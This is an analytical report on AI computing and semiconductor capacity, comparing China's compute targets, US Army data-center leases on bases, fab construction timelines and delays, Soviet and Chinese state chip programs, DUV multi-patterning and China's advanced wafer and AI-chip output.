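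Central direction does not necessarily make construction faster. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* summarizes Amelia Michael's report for the research organization GovAI on whether the United Arab Emirates, another state with strong central control, has an advantage in building data centers. She estimates that the United States keeps structural advantages.

### China's target for 2030

In September 2026, China's industry ministry set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030 (one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second). The country had 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, 177% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

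If the deadline is the end of 2030, the required annual growth from June is:

(9,800 / 2,185)^(1/4.5) − 1 ≈ 40%

Reaching the target from September's 2,592 EFLOPS would require capacity to grow about 37% a year, compared with recent growth of 146%. At that recent rate, China would reach the target in early 2028, almost three years ahead of schedule. Unlike the Soviet order for 10,000 tanks, the target requires slower growth than China has recently achieved. The planners may expect chip supply to hold growth back, or they may have chosen a target they were confident of beating.

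TechNode doesn't state whether the ministry counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations, a choice that changes the official total by a factor of about two. The growth rate is unaffected, provided the ministry keeps using the same precision. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips to H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, as Epoch does, but that doesn't show which precision the ministry uses.

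| | If the ministry counts 16-bit operations | If it counts 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026: 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 million |
| Target for 2030: 9,800 EFLOPS | 9.9 million | 5.0 million |

On either reading, the target is modest compared with the American buildup. Colossus 2 alone has two-thirds to four-thirds of the computing capacity officially reported for all of China in June. Epoch estimated that customers worldwide had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, which is more than even the higher reading of the 2030 target.

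Electricity is unlikely to stop China from meeting the target. At Horinger's efficiency, the additional capacity would need 8 to 16 gigawatts of IT power over four and a half years, which is manageable for the world's largest electricity system. Newer chips should need less. Chip supply is the tighter limit. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

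The plan also provides for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, or about $105 billion a year, not all of it for AI. Epoch estimates that American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, which is more than $400 billion a year. But companies are spending that money, and the government doesn't control the resulting computing capacity.

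### Idle capacity under "East Data, West Computing"

China's total may overstate how much useful computing it gets. In 2022 the government launched the "East Data, West Computing" program to build data centers in inland regions, where land and electricity are cheap, and send them work from the crowded east. Inland data centers suit training runs and data storage, which don't need instant responses, but are less convenient for services that have to respond quickly to users in Shanghai or Shenzhen.

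Inner Mongolia is one of the program's hubs. Epoch cites a rack occupancy rate of about 76% for its Horinger New Area, the development zone around Huawei's site, so nearly a quarter of the racks were empty. Occupancy is only a rough guide to use, because a full rack may contain chips that do little work. The zone also may not represent the whole program.

Empty racks have some value to a state that wants to build up quickly, because the building, power and cooling are ready and chips could be running within months of delivery. Idle chips would be more valuable, because the government could take them over without shutting down commercial services. But they may be hard to combine. TechNode reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI processors each. Engineers would have to link several of these facilities, possibly with different kinds of chips, for a training run as large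 as those at the American frontier. The new plan includes some clusters of 100,000 processors or more, which would reduce that problem.

### Data centers on American military bases

The US Army is trying to get data centers without paying for them. In late March 2026 it conditionally selected developers for sites at Fort Bliss, Texas, and Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Private companies would build and run the data centers on unused Army land and give the Army access to computing power in exchange (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers on at least 4*).

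李's article *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power") reports that the investment firm Carlyle is to develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and the data center company CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway. Each project should cost about $2 billion. The developers would pay for everything, including construction, operation and eventual removal. The Fort Bliss project is due to start operating in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, and the Dugway project in fiscal 2029.

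Two billion dollars doesn't buy much AI computing. At Epoch's typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, including chips, it would pay for about 45 megawatts. At Colossus 2's cost of roughly $32,000 per H100-equivalent, it would buy about 62,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of what Colossus 2 has now. If the $2 billion excludes chips, the sites could be a few times larger, but the chips would be an additional cost.

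Neither Nieberg nor 李 gives the share of computing power that the Army would receive. The legal minimum may be small. The projects use leases that require rent, in money or in kind, of at least the market value of the land. If the land at Fort Bliss were worth $10,000 an acre, for example, the site would be worth about $14 million, less than 1% of the project's cost. The Army may have negotiated for more, but an analyst shouldn't count all the chips on a military base as military compute.

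The selections opened exclusive negotiations, with an environmental review to follow. Neither article describes any construction at either base, which makes the September 2027 opening date for Fort Bliss doubtful. Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing. On the same schedule, Fort Bliss would have needed to start clearing land in May 2026. A small first phase could still meet the deadline if the developer builds as fast as Giga Energy promises. Nearby in El Paso, Meta and BlackRock plan a one-gigawatt campus and expect its first capacity in 2028, according to Telecompaper's *Meta and BlackRock announce 1 GW data centre campus in El Paso*.

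On November 19, 2026, the Army offered land at nine more bases under new terms, from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals At* (2026) explains that developers can propose a power plant alone or with a data center, but not a data center alone. They must finance the project themselves and find their own customers. The Army doesn't commit to buy any electricity or computing capacity.

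The Army does require the developer to be able to supply the base with backup power within an hour of a grid failure, and to keep supplying it for at least 14 days. A developer could meet all the requirements without giving the Army any chips, so the offer is mainly a way to protect bases from blackouts. It could also produce military compute, since the Army's first preference among data centers is for isolated, hardened ones that can handle top-secret work.

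An earlier effort by military departments and other federal agencies to attract data center developers to federal land, in 2025, drew limited interest and had "mixed results", according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases*. Companies seemed wary of federal lease terms, environmental reviews and security rules when they could build on private land instead. Growing local opposition may make bases more attractive, because some are exempt from certain state and local rules, but the Army still asks developers how they would handle neighbors' objections.

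The land also varies. TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* reports that the Blue Grass Army Depot site in Kentucky has a power line but no water distribution, and that groundwater contamination restricts drilling at Tooele Army Depot in Utah. Forest covers the parcels at Fort Bragg.

Proposals for the new sites are due on January 18, 2027. The Army took about three months, from June to September 2026, to go from opening a round of power projects to making conditional awards, so it could choose developers for these sites by spring. It must then complete an environmental review before it signs a lease, and developers have up to five years after signing to supply their data centers with full power. If the Army signs at the end of 2027, a site could take until the end of 2032 to reach full power and still be on schedule.

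## How long a chip plant takes when the equipment can be bought

A new fab takes longer to build than the data centers it supplies, even when the builder can order all the equipment. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. Intel's first plant in Ohio is now expected to take eight or nine years.

### From an empty site to a working server

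A fab needs a large plot with little vibration, plenty of water and a reliable electricity supply. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites estimates that a fab uses five million gallons of water a day and that a leading-edge fab uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Air permits for some large American projects took 12 to 18 months. VerWey also warned that federal subsidies could trigger environmental reviews, which averaged four and a half years in the 2010s. Congress later exempted many subsidized chip plants from these reviews. Singapore saves time by preparing industrial estates with roads and power before a company arrives.

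Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, estimates that the facility costs $4–6 billion of the more than $20 billion for the whole plant, according to Semiconductor Digest. Most of the rest pays for equipment. A large fab can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to power, gases and other supplies. An EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers.

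Installation overlaps with process qualification, in which engineers run test wafers through every step until the results are good enough to sell. The OECD's *The chip landscape* calls the first of these wafers "first silicon" and counts a fab as in production from that point, which can be long before customers get any chips.

Qualification takes time because a process that makes working transistors can still fail to make working chips. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) explains that chipmakers test a new process on SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Each SRAM cell normally has six transistors and their wiring, and a processor can contain hundreds of millions of cells. Repeating the cell so many times exposes faults that tests of single transistors miss.

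Yield then rises as engineers find the causes of defects. CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) ("Samsung's American Factory Begins Producing 2 nm Chips") cites an estimate of about 60% for Samsung's newest process in 2026 and later press reports of about 80%. If both figures are right, Samsung gets about a third more working chips from the same number of wafers.

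Even at a mature fab, a leading-edge wafer takes three to four months to process as a rule of thumb, and testing, packaging and server assembly take about two more. The first chips from a fab that starts volume production in July therefore reach a data center around the end of the year.

### Two measurements that start at different points

VerWey used a commercial database, World Fab Forecast, to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production at 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

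| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |
| All 635 fabs | 682 | 22 |

In the United States, the average time to build a fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. In China, the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when the country built 95 fabs. Many of China's largest and most advanced fabs belonged to foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC, so the Chinese average is weak evidence of how fast Chinese companies can build one.

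VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. But the measurement begins when construction does, so it excludes time spent getting permits beforehand. That time could make American projects even slower overall, though it can't explain the rise from 665 to 918 days. The sample also includes only fabs that were producing by December 2020. A slow project that began in 2018 would be missing, which probably makes the averages for the 2010s too low.

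Blaschitz's figures for the United States (38 months) and Europe (34 months) start earlier, at permitting and design, and run until the fab can start processing wafers. His figure for Taiwan, about 20 months, comes from one very large American-owned fab, and Semiconductor Digest doesn't give its starting point.

Most of the difference between the 24-month and 38-month figures for American construction comes from the choice of period and starting point, so putting them in one table would wrongly suggest that construction had slowed by 14 months. The CSET average for the 2010s was already 30 months, and permitting and design could plausibly account for the other eight.

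In Taiwan, the CSET average for the 2010s was 21 months, close to the 20 months in Blaschitz's example, which suggests that his figure covers construction only. If so, his claim that a fab takes twice as long in the West compares periods that are measured differently. On CSET's figures, American fabs took 43% longer than Taiwanese ones. Adding eight months to Blaschitz's Taiwanese example gives a similar gap of 36%.

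Blaschitz attributes the gap to experience. Taiwanese builders put up fabs so often that they can work from drawings that leave out half the detail a Western contractor would need. A government can relax permit rules quickly, but builders need several projects to gain that kind of experience.

At the American figure of 38 months, a company with a proven process that decides in January 2027 to build a new American fab could start its first wafers in March 2030. Qualification might then take six to twelve months, and processing, packaging and assembly another six. The first servers with chips from volume production would be ready between March and September 2031, more than four years after the decision, and large numbers would come later.

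### Announced dates and actual ones

In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced that it would start building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and begin production in 2024, with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. The company later announced a one-year delay, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that volume production began in late 2024, as originally planned. The fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona*. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that output was still ramping up in July 2026.

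TSMC's second Arizona fab is about a year behind its original schedule. In December 2022 the company planned to start production there in 2026. 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, a Taiwanese report on TSMC's October 2026 investor call, gives a start date in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than the company had most recently expected.

The second fab should take nine to twelve months to go from receiving its equipment to volume production. The third is due to receive its equipment in September 2027, so at the same pace it would reach volume production between June and September 2028. TSMC was preparing the site for a fourth fab in July 2026 and broke ground on the fifth phase of the campus on December 4.

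Samsung started building its first fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2022 and planned to open it in the second half of 2024. CNews reported in September 2026 that trial production would begin by early October. In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) put trial operations in December and mass production in 2027. The two outlets may mean different things by a trial, but even the earlier date would be about two years behind Samsung's plan.

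Intel's Ohio project has the longest delay. According to ENR, Intel first expected to begin production there in 2025, then in 2027, and now in 2030 or 2031. It put up the first major structural truss in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel’s $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*. The second Ohio fab is due to begin operating in 2032.

Rapidus, founded in 2022 to revive leading-edge chipmaking in Japan, planned to start mass production in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. On December 3, 2026, it postponed some cutting-edge chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* (2026). Other chips are still due by March 2028. Alto Adige's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, identifies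 the postponed chips as high-performance designs, including AI chips, which would probably bring the largest orders.

| Plant | First target for production | Position in December 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 | None |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 | About 1 year |
| Samsung Taylor, first fab | Second half of 2024 | Trial operations due in December 2026, volume in 2027 | 2 to 2½ years to trial operations |
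| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | Due in 2030 or 2031 | 5 to 6 years |
| Rapidus, standard chips | Fiscal 2027 | Due by March 2028 | None so far |
| Rapidus, high-performance chips | Fiscal 2027 | Due in fiscal 2028 or later | 1 year or more |

Several of these targets give only a year, so a one-year slip could be anything from a few months to nearly two years. Every row except the first also relies on dates still in the future.

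### What subsidies changed

Subsidies helped bring plants to places where construction is expensive. Blaschitz estimates that equipment costs about the same in the United States and Taiwan, but that the rest of a fab costs about twice as much to build in the United States. The 2022 CHIPS Act offered grants and loans to offset some of that cost. Japan has committed about $15 billion to Rapidus, which had no manufacturing record and would have struggled to raise the money privately.

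It is harder to show that the money made construction faster. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion in grants became final only in November 2024, around the time its first fab began volume production. TSMC may have built the fab partly because it expected the money, but the final award came too late to speed up construction. Waiting for a subsidy can also delay construction. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* attributes an earlier postponement at Taylor to Samsung's wait for its CHIPS Act funds.

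Subsidies also don't guarantee customers. Intel reached its funding agreement in November 2024 but announced later dates for its Ohio plant three months afterward. Fortune (2025) links the delay to financial problems and the departure of the chief executive. Intel later slowed work further to match spending to demand. Samsung, by contrast, sped up construction in Texas after signing a contract with Tesla worth about $16.5 billion in July 2025, according to CNews.

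A government that needs chips for its own forces could remove this cause of delay by ordering them. Intel said in 2025 that it was keeping the ability to speed up work in Ohio, so its 2030–2031 date doesn't show how long the plant would take with a guaranteed buyer. The government would still have to wait for the plant to be finished and equipped, and for its manufacturing process to work.

Rapidus's first transistors worked in July 2025. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Tom's Hardware, say the company then missed a summer 2026 deadline for working SRAM and had contamination in its cleanroom. Rapidus attributes the December postponement to customers' rising technical demands, which delayed the process design kit, the information customers need to check whether the fab can make their chips. If its standard chips arrive by March 2028, Rapidus will have taken up to 32 months to get from its first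 working transistors to production.

Potential customers hesitate for the same reason. Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) quotes an unnamed executive who fears losing access to TSMC if a move to Rapidus fails. A government can cover some of that risk or buy the first chips itself, but a new chipmaker still has to learn how to make them.

### Expanding an existing plant

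CSET's averages exclude expansions, which companies like Samsung and TSMC often use to add capacity. An existing site has trained staff, suppliers and utilities, and sometimes an empty building. The time saved depends mostly on how much of the building is already there.

| Starting point | Example | Planned or actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Finished building | TSMC Arizona, second fab | 9–12 months from equipment arrival to volume production |
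| Finished building | Intel's Fab 62, Arizona | Up to 26 months from equipment installation to operation |
| Land beside a fab that is nearly ready | Samsung Taylor, second fab | 38–49 months from ground-breaking to volume production |
| New site | TSMC Arizona, first fab | 3–4 years from ground-breaking to volume production |

A second fab beside an existing one may be no faster to build than the first. At Taylor, Samsung laid some of the second fab's foundations while building the first, and the city prepared its permit reviews early in 2026, according to a Korean report from October (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*). Samsung still plans to break ground in November 2026 and bring in equipment 27 months later, in February 2029.

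A chip plant may still be years from operating when its building is finished. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel completed the fab's shell before it began installing machines in October 2026. The company expects operations to start by the end of 2028 and has not announced which process the fab will use.

The quickest option is to convert working equipment. TSMC is moving machines from its 5-nanometer process to its newer 3-nanometer one in Taiwan, where it already has the staff and a proven process. This lets it make more 3-nanometer chips without a new building, but fewer 5-nanometer ones. A government could order a similar shift in an emergency.

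### EUV machines, memory and packaging

ASML makes only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and a buyer normally has to order one a year or more in advance. That wait can overlap with construction on a new site, but if the building is already finished, it directly delays the start of production. An emergency program that builds several fabs at once may therefore have cleanrooms sitting empty. The US government couldn't use the Defense Production Act to move ahead of other buyers, because the act gives it no power over a Dutch factory.

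Little spare capacity is available at existing plants. Samsung's 4-nanometer line in South Korea has run at full capacity since late 2025, and the company has raised some prices by up to 15%, according to CNews. In July 2026 Samsung said demand for its advanced processes was growing faster than it could add capacity.

High-bandwidth memory is starting to compete with processors for advanced fabs. Each memory stack sits on a base chip that controls it, and some newer designs use an advanced process for that chip. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relaying a Reuters report, says that orders for base chips already cover the entire planned output of Samsung's second Taylor fab, with most going to the chip designer AMD and the rest to Nvidia. Samsung declined to comment. If the report is right, customers have claimed that output more than three years before the fab starts volume production. The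 base chips also need stacks of ordinary memory chips on top, which come from different factories.

TSMC plans to build two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, but until they open, TSMC must package AI processors elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung has abandoned a packaging plant it planned in Texas. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico and assembly and testing in Arizona. This gives the United States an alternative, though customers may have to adapt their designs to Intel's methods. If war or a blockade cut off Taiwan's packaging plants, new fabs in Arizona could keep processing wafers, but some of those wafers might not be packaged into finished AI processors.

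## State programs to build a home chip industry, from the Soviet Union to China today

Even companies that can order the best equipment need four years or more to bring a new American fab into volume production. A state that suppliers refuse to sell to must also develop the machines itself, or make do with the ones it already owns. The Soviet Union tried to build an independent chip industry for three decades and never caught up. China has come much further, but it still prints its best chips mainly on imported machines.

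### Zelenograd and the policy of copying

In 1958, American engineers made the first integrated circuits, which combine several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. A plant in Riga began supplying a Soviet integrated circuit in 1962. On August 8 of that year, the Soviet leadership ordered a national microelectronics center in a new town outside Moscow. The town was soon renamed Zelenograd.

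The center at Zelenograd grew quickly. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* (Malashevich and Malashevich) lists nine institutes and other bodies that opened there between 1962 and 1969. Its first products came in 1964, two years after the decree. One institute director said that equipment from a Leningrad design bureau had saved two to three years of waiting. The center employed 12,800 people by early 1971, and by 1976 it headed a network of 39 enterprises with almost 80,000 employees. A shortage of staff or official support therefore doesn't explain what followed.

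Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM, which kept chipmaking equipment, materials and measuring instruments from the Soviets. Spies and middlemen got around the controls but obtained only small quantities. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) retells how the engineer Boris Malin brought a Texas Instruments chip home from a year of study in Pennsylvania. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, told his engineers to copy it.

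Copying a chip meant recreating the process that made it. Malashevich and Malashevich write that exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and equipment differed from American ones, so engineers sometimes made a chip with the same function or designed their own. By the 1980s the Soviets wanted more than sample chips, and the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) relays a CIA warning that they would try harder to acquire complete industrial processes and equipment.

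Estimates of the Soviet lag vary partly because they measure different things. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the Soviets about five years behind the West in technology for future weapons, but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put them at least three years behind in internal computer memory and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage, and projected that the overall gap would grow slightly. Asia Times (2022) puts the lag at seven to ten years in the late 1980s and attributes it partly to secrecy and purges of Jewish staff at Zelenograd.

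| Date | Soviet lag | What is compared |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | About 4 years | First integrated circuits |
| 1979 | About 5 years | Intel's 8080 processor (1974) and a Soviet computer with a copy of it |
| 1985 | About 7 years | Intel's 8086 processor (1978) and its Soviet copy |
| 1985 | 3 to more than 10 years | Computer technologies, by the CIA's estimate |
| Late 1980s | 7 to 10 years | Chips and electronics, by Asia Times' account |

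Even a constant lag in years would have meant a large gap in transistor count. If the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles every two years, a copy that arrives five years late has about a sixth as many as the latest original, and one seven years late has about an eleventh. The lag also reinforced itself. According to the CIA (1985), the Soviets trailed in computer-aided design partly because they lacked good computers.

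Military need did not close the gap either. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) describes how Mikhail Gorbachev pressed industry for more microelectronics and computers. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reported a year later that the Pentagon still saw a sizable American advantage in microelectronics, though it considered Soviet tanks and artillery as good as Western ones or better. The Soviet Union could field strong forces using old chips, but it could not field the newest computing.

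### Projects 908 and 909

In the 1990s, foreign firms were willing to sell China chip technology, though not the latest. Chinese officials were slow to buy it, which held back the country's chip projects.

Project 908, named for August 1990, was meant to give the state-owned company Huajing in Wuxi a modern plant. In the usual Chinese account, approvals took two years, licensing a process from the American firm Lucent three, and construction two. The plant opened with a 0.9-micron process (a micron is 1,000 nanometers), which Intel had moved beyond roughly eight years earlier. Intel was by then making 0.25-micron chips. The plant's early output was reportedly only about 800 wafers a month.

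Project 909 moved faster because China's top leaders backed it. They decided on it at the end of 1995, and the new company, Hua Hong, signed a joint venture agreement with the Japanese chipmaker NEC in May 1997. Construction of the Shanghai plant began that July, and production started in February 1999. NEC's 0.35-micron process was about four years behind Intel's.

| | Project 908 | Project 909 |
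|---|---|---|
| Approvals and licensing | 5 years | 1 year and 5 months |
| Construction | 2 years | 1 year and 7 months |
| Decision to first output | 7 years | Just over 3 years |
| Age of the technology at first output | About 8 years | About 4 years |

Construction took about as long in Project 909 as in Project 908, so nearly all the time that Project 909 saved came from faster decisions. But Project 909 depended on NEC for its manufacturing process and its main product, memory chips. When memory prices collapsed in 2001, the plant lost a lot of money and switched to making chips for other companies.

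Samsung, a latecomer with full access to foreign tools, caught up with the leading memory chip makers in about a decade. The South Korean company announced its move into advanced memory in February 1983, backed by cheap credit from a government that wanted a domestic chip industry. It licensed a design from Micron and bought American and Japanese equipment. By the end of the year it had a working 64-kilobit chip, about four years behind the leaders. In 1992 it was among the first to develop a 64-megabit chip.

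Samsung took about nine years to reach the frontier in memory chips. Taiwan took longer with processors. It licensed its first chipmaking process from the American firm RCA in 1976, and TSMC did not clearly pass Intel until around 2018. Samsung and TSMC could buy the same machines as their rivals, but the Soviet Union could not do so at the leading edge, and China cannot today.

### Printing 7-nanometer chips without EUV

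China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometer-class chips by 2021, about three years after TSMC, and has since moved to 5-nanometer-class chips. These names label generations of technology and don't describe the size of any part.

SMIC prints them with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a much longer wavelength than EUV. Its best machines are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

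line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process and is rarely below 0.28 in production. For an immersion machine, with light of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35:

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometers

Lines 40 nanometers wide with equal gaps repeat every 80 nanometers, but the densest wiring on a 7-nanometer-class chip repeats about every 40 nanometers. A standard EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and has a numerical aperture of 0.33. The formula then gives a minimum line width of about 11 nanometers, so the machine can print that wiring in one exposure.

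Manufacturers get around the DUV limit by patterning the same layer more than once. They can print and etch every other line, then print the lines in between. Or they can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line itself, which leaves two narrow lines where there was one. Repeating the coating and removal gives four lines for each one printed. Further exposures then cut the lines to the right lengths.

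Repeated patterning works, and TSMC used it for its first 7-nanometer process in 2018. But each additional step takes time on scarce machines, so the same fab finishes fewer wafers. Each step also adds chances for defects from dust, uneven etching or misalignment by a few nanometers. Intel relied heavily on repeated patterning for its 10-nanometer process, which reached high volume in 2019, about three years late.

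Large AI chips suffer most from the extra defects. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

At 0.14 defects per square centimeter, 87% of one-square-centimeter phone processors work, but only about 40% of 6.65-square-centimeter AI chips do. If additional patterning steps double the defects, the yield falls to 76% for the phone processors and 16% for the AI chips. Designers can recover some defective AI chips by switching off the damaged parts. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, twice the yield a year earlier.

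### How many advanced wafers China makes

Estimates of China's advanced chip capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites Nikkei's February figure of under 20,000 wafers a month. The chipmakers planned to reach 100,000 in one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a SemiAnalysis model estimate of nearly 50,000 for SMIC alone in 2025.

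The two figures probably cover different ranges of chips. Nikkei's covers the 7- and 5-nanometer classes, while SemiAnalysis's covers "advanced" production, which may include older processes. An estimate by the bank UBS, also relayed by Tom's Hardware, supports the lower figure. It put total Chinese capacity for chips of 28 nanometers and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. If that is right, 7-nanometer capacity must be considerably smaller. Installed capacity can also exceed output, especially when tools are missing.

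SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the purchased machines might not form working production lines that year. A fab with plenty of lithography machines but too few inspection tools can run only as many wafers as it can inspect. An analyst who estimates capacity from customs records of imported lithography machines will therefore overestimate it.

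SMIC's accounts provide a check on the targets. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) ("SMIC's Third-Quarter Revenue and Margin Beat Guidance, Net Profit Falls 10.6%") gives its total capacity as 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. That equals about 496,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips, which have 2.25 times the area. The total had grown by about 9,000 a month since the previous quarter, which matches Zhao's forecast of around 40,000 for the whole year.

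Those numbers cover everything SMIC makes, most of it older chips for cars, appliances and phones. Nikkei's near-term target requires about 80,000 additional advanced wafers a month. SMIC would need two years to add that much even if it added nothing else, so other companies would have to contribute. The additional 500,000 wafers by 2030 would all be of the most difficult kind to make, and they about equal SMIC's entire present capacity. SMIC also has little room to produce more from its existing lines, which ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter.

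The other companies are less advanced than SMIC. Tom's Hardware reports that Hua Hong, under pressure from central and regional authorities, is expanding production at 28 and 22 nanometers with Huawei's help, and that companies linked to Huawei are building pilot lines for more advanced chips. Hua Hong has since acquired the chipmaker Huali Microelectronics, Feng (2026) reports in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*. But its chairman still describes it as a specialty manufacturer, with growing demand for microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips. SMIC is the main source of advanced chips for now, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider its limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design.

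The target of 100,000 looks possible by about 2028 to 2030 if China can keep importing tools. The additional 500,000 by 2030 does not look possible, because SMIC is growing far too slowly and the supply of equipment is far too small.

### From wafers to AI chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI processor in 2025, combines two chips of about 665 square millimeters each. The number of such chips that fit on a round wafer is approximately:

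chips per wafer = π × (d/2)² / A − π × d / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimeters, and A is the chip's area. The second term subtracts the incomplete chips at the edge:

70,686 / 665 − 942 / 36.5 ≈ 80

With a yield of 40%, each wafer gives 32 working chips, or enough for 16 processors. At 20,000 wafers a month:

20,000 × 12 × 16 = 3.84 million processors a year

Each has about 0.8 times the peak speed of an H100, so the total is about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. The table shows the number of processors per year under other assumptions.

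| Wafers a month | 20% yield | 40% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.9 million | 3.8 million | 5.8 million |
| 50,000 | 4.8 million | 9.6 million | 14.4 million |
| 100,000 | 9.6 million | 19.2 million | 28.8 million |

These are upper limits, because they assume that every advanced wafer goes to AI chips and that no processor is lost in packaging or lacks memory. Actual output must be much lower. China's official AI computing capacity grew by 407 EFLOPS between June and September 2026. At that pace, China would add 0.8 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year, depending on how the ministry counts operations. Even with imported chips included, that is at most about half the output calculated from the lowest wafer estimate.

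Huawei's deployments are also well below the limit. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports more than 1,000 910C "super-nodes", Huawei's name for tightly linked groups of processors. If each has the full 384, they contain about 384,000 processors, a tenth of one year's upper limit. The total is higher because Huawei also sells the 910C in smaller systems, but TSMC made some of the 910C's chips before it cut off the supply.

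Phone processors account for part of the difference, since SMIC makes them on the same lines. Limited memory supply probably accounts for more. Each 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 3.84 million processors would need about 31 million stacks, and the United States restricts sales of that memory to China.

The output is still large by military standards. Even if China made only a quarter of the 3.84 million processors, its armed forces could collect 100,000 in about five weeks if they had priority over other buyers. Chip supply therefore doesn't prevent China from running capable models for its military now, but it does limit how large a model China can train and how many civilian users it can serve at the same time.

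### The Chinese EUV machine

China needs its own EUV machines to print smaller features without adding more and more patterning steps. A Reuters investigation in December 2025 found that it had a prototype. According to Jacobs's summary in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished the machine in early 2025. It filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip. Huawei coordinates the project, and about 100 young engineers take apart and rebuild components from older machines.

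China's government wants its prototype EUV machine to produce working chips in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) ("China Is Developing an Advanced EUV Lithography Machine").

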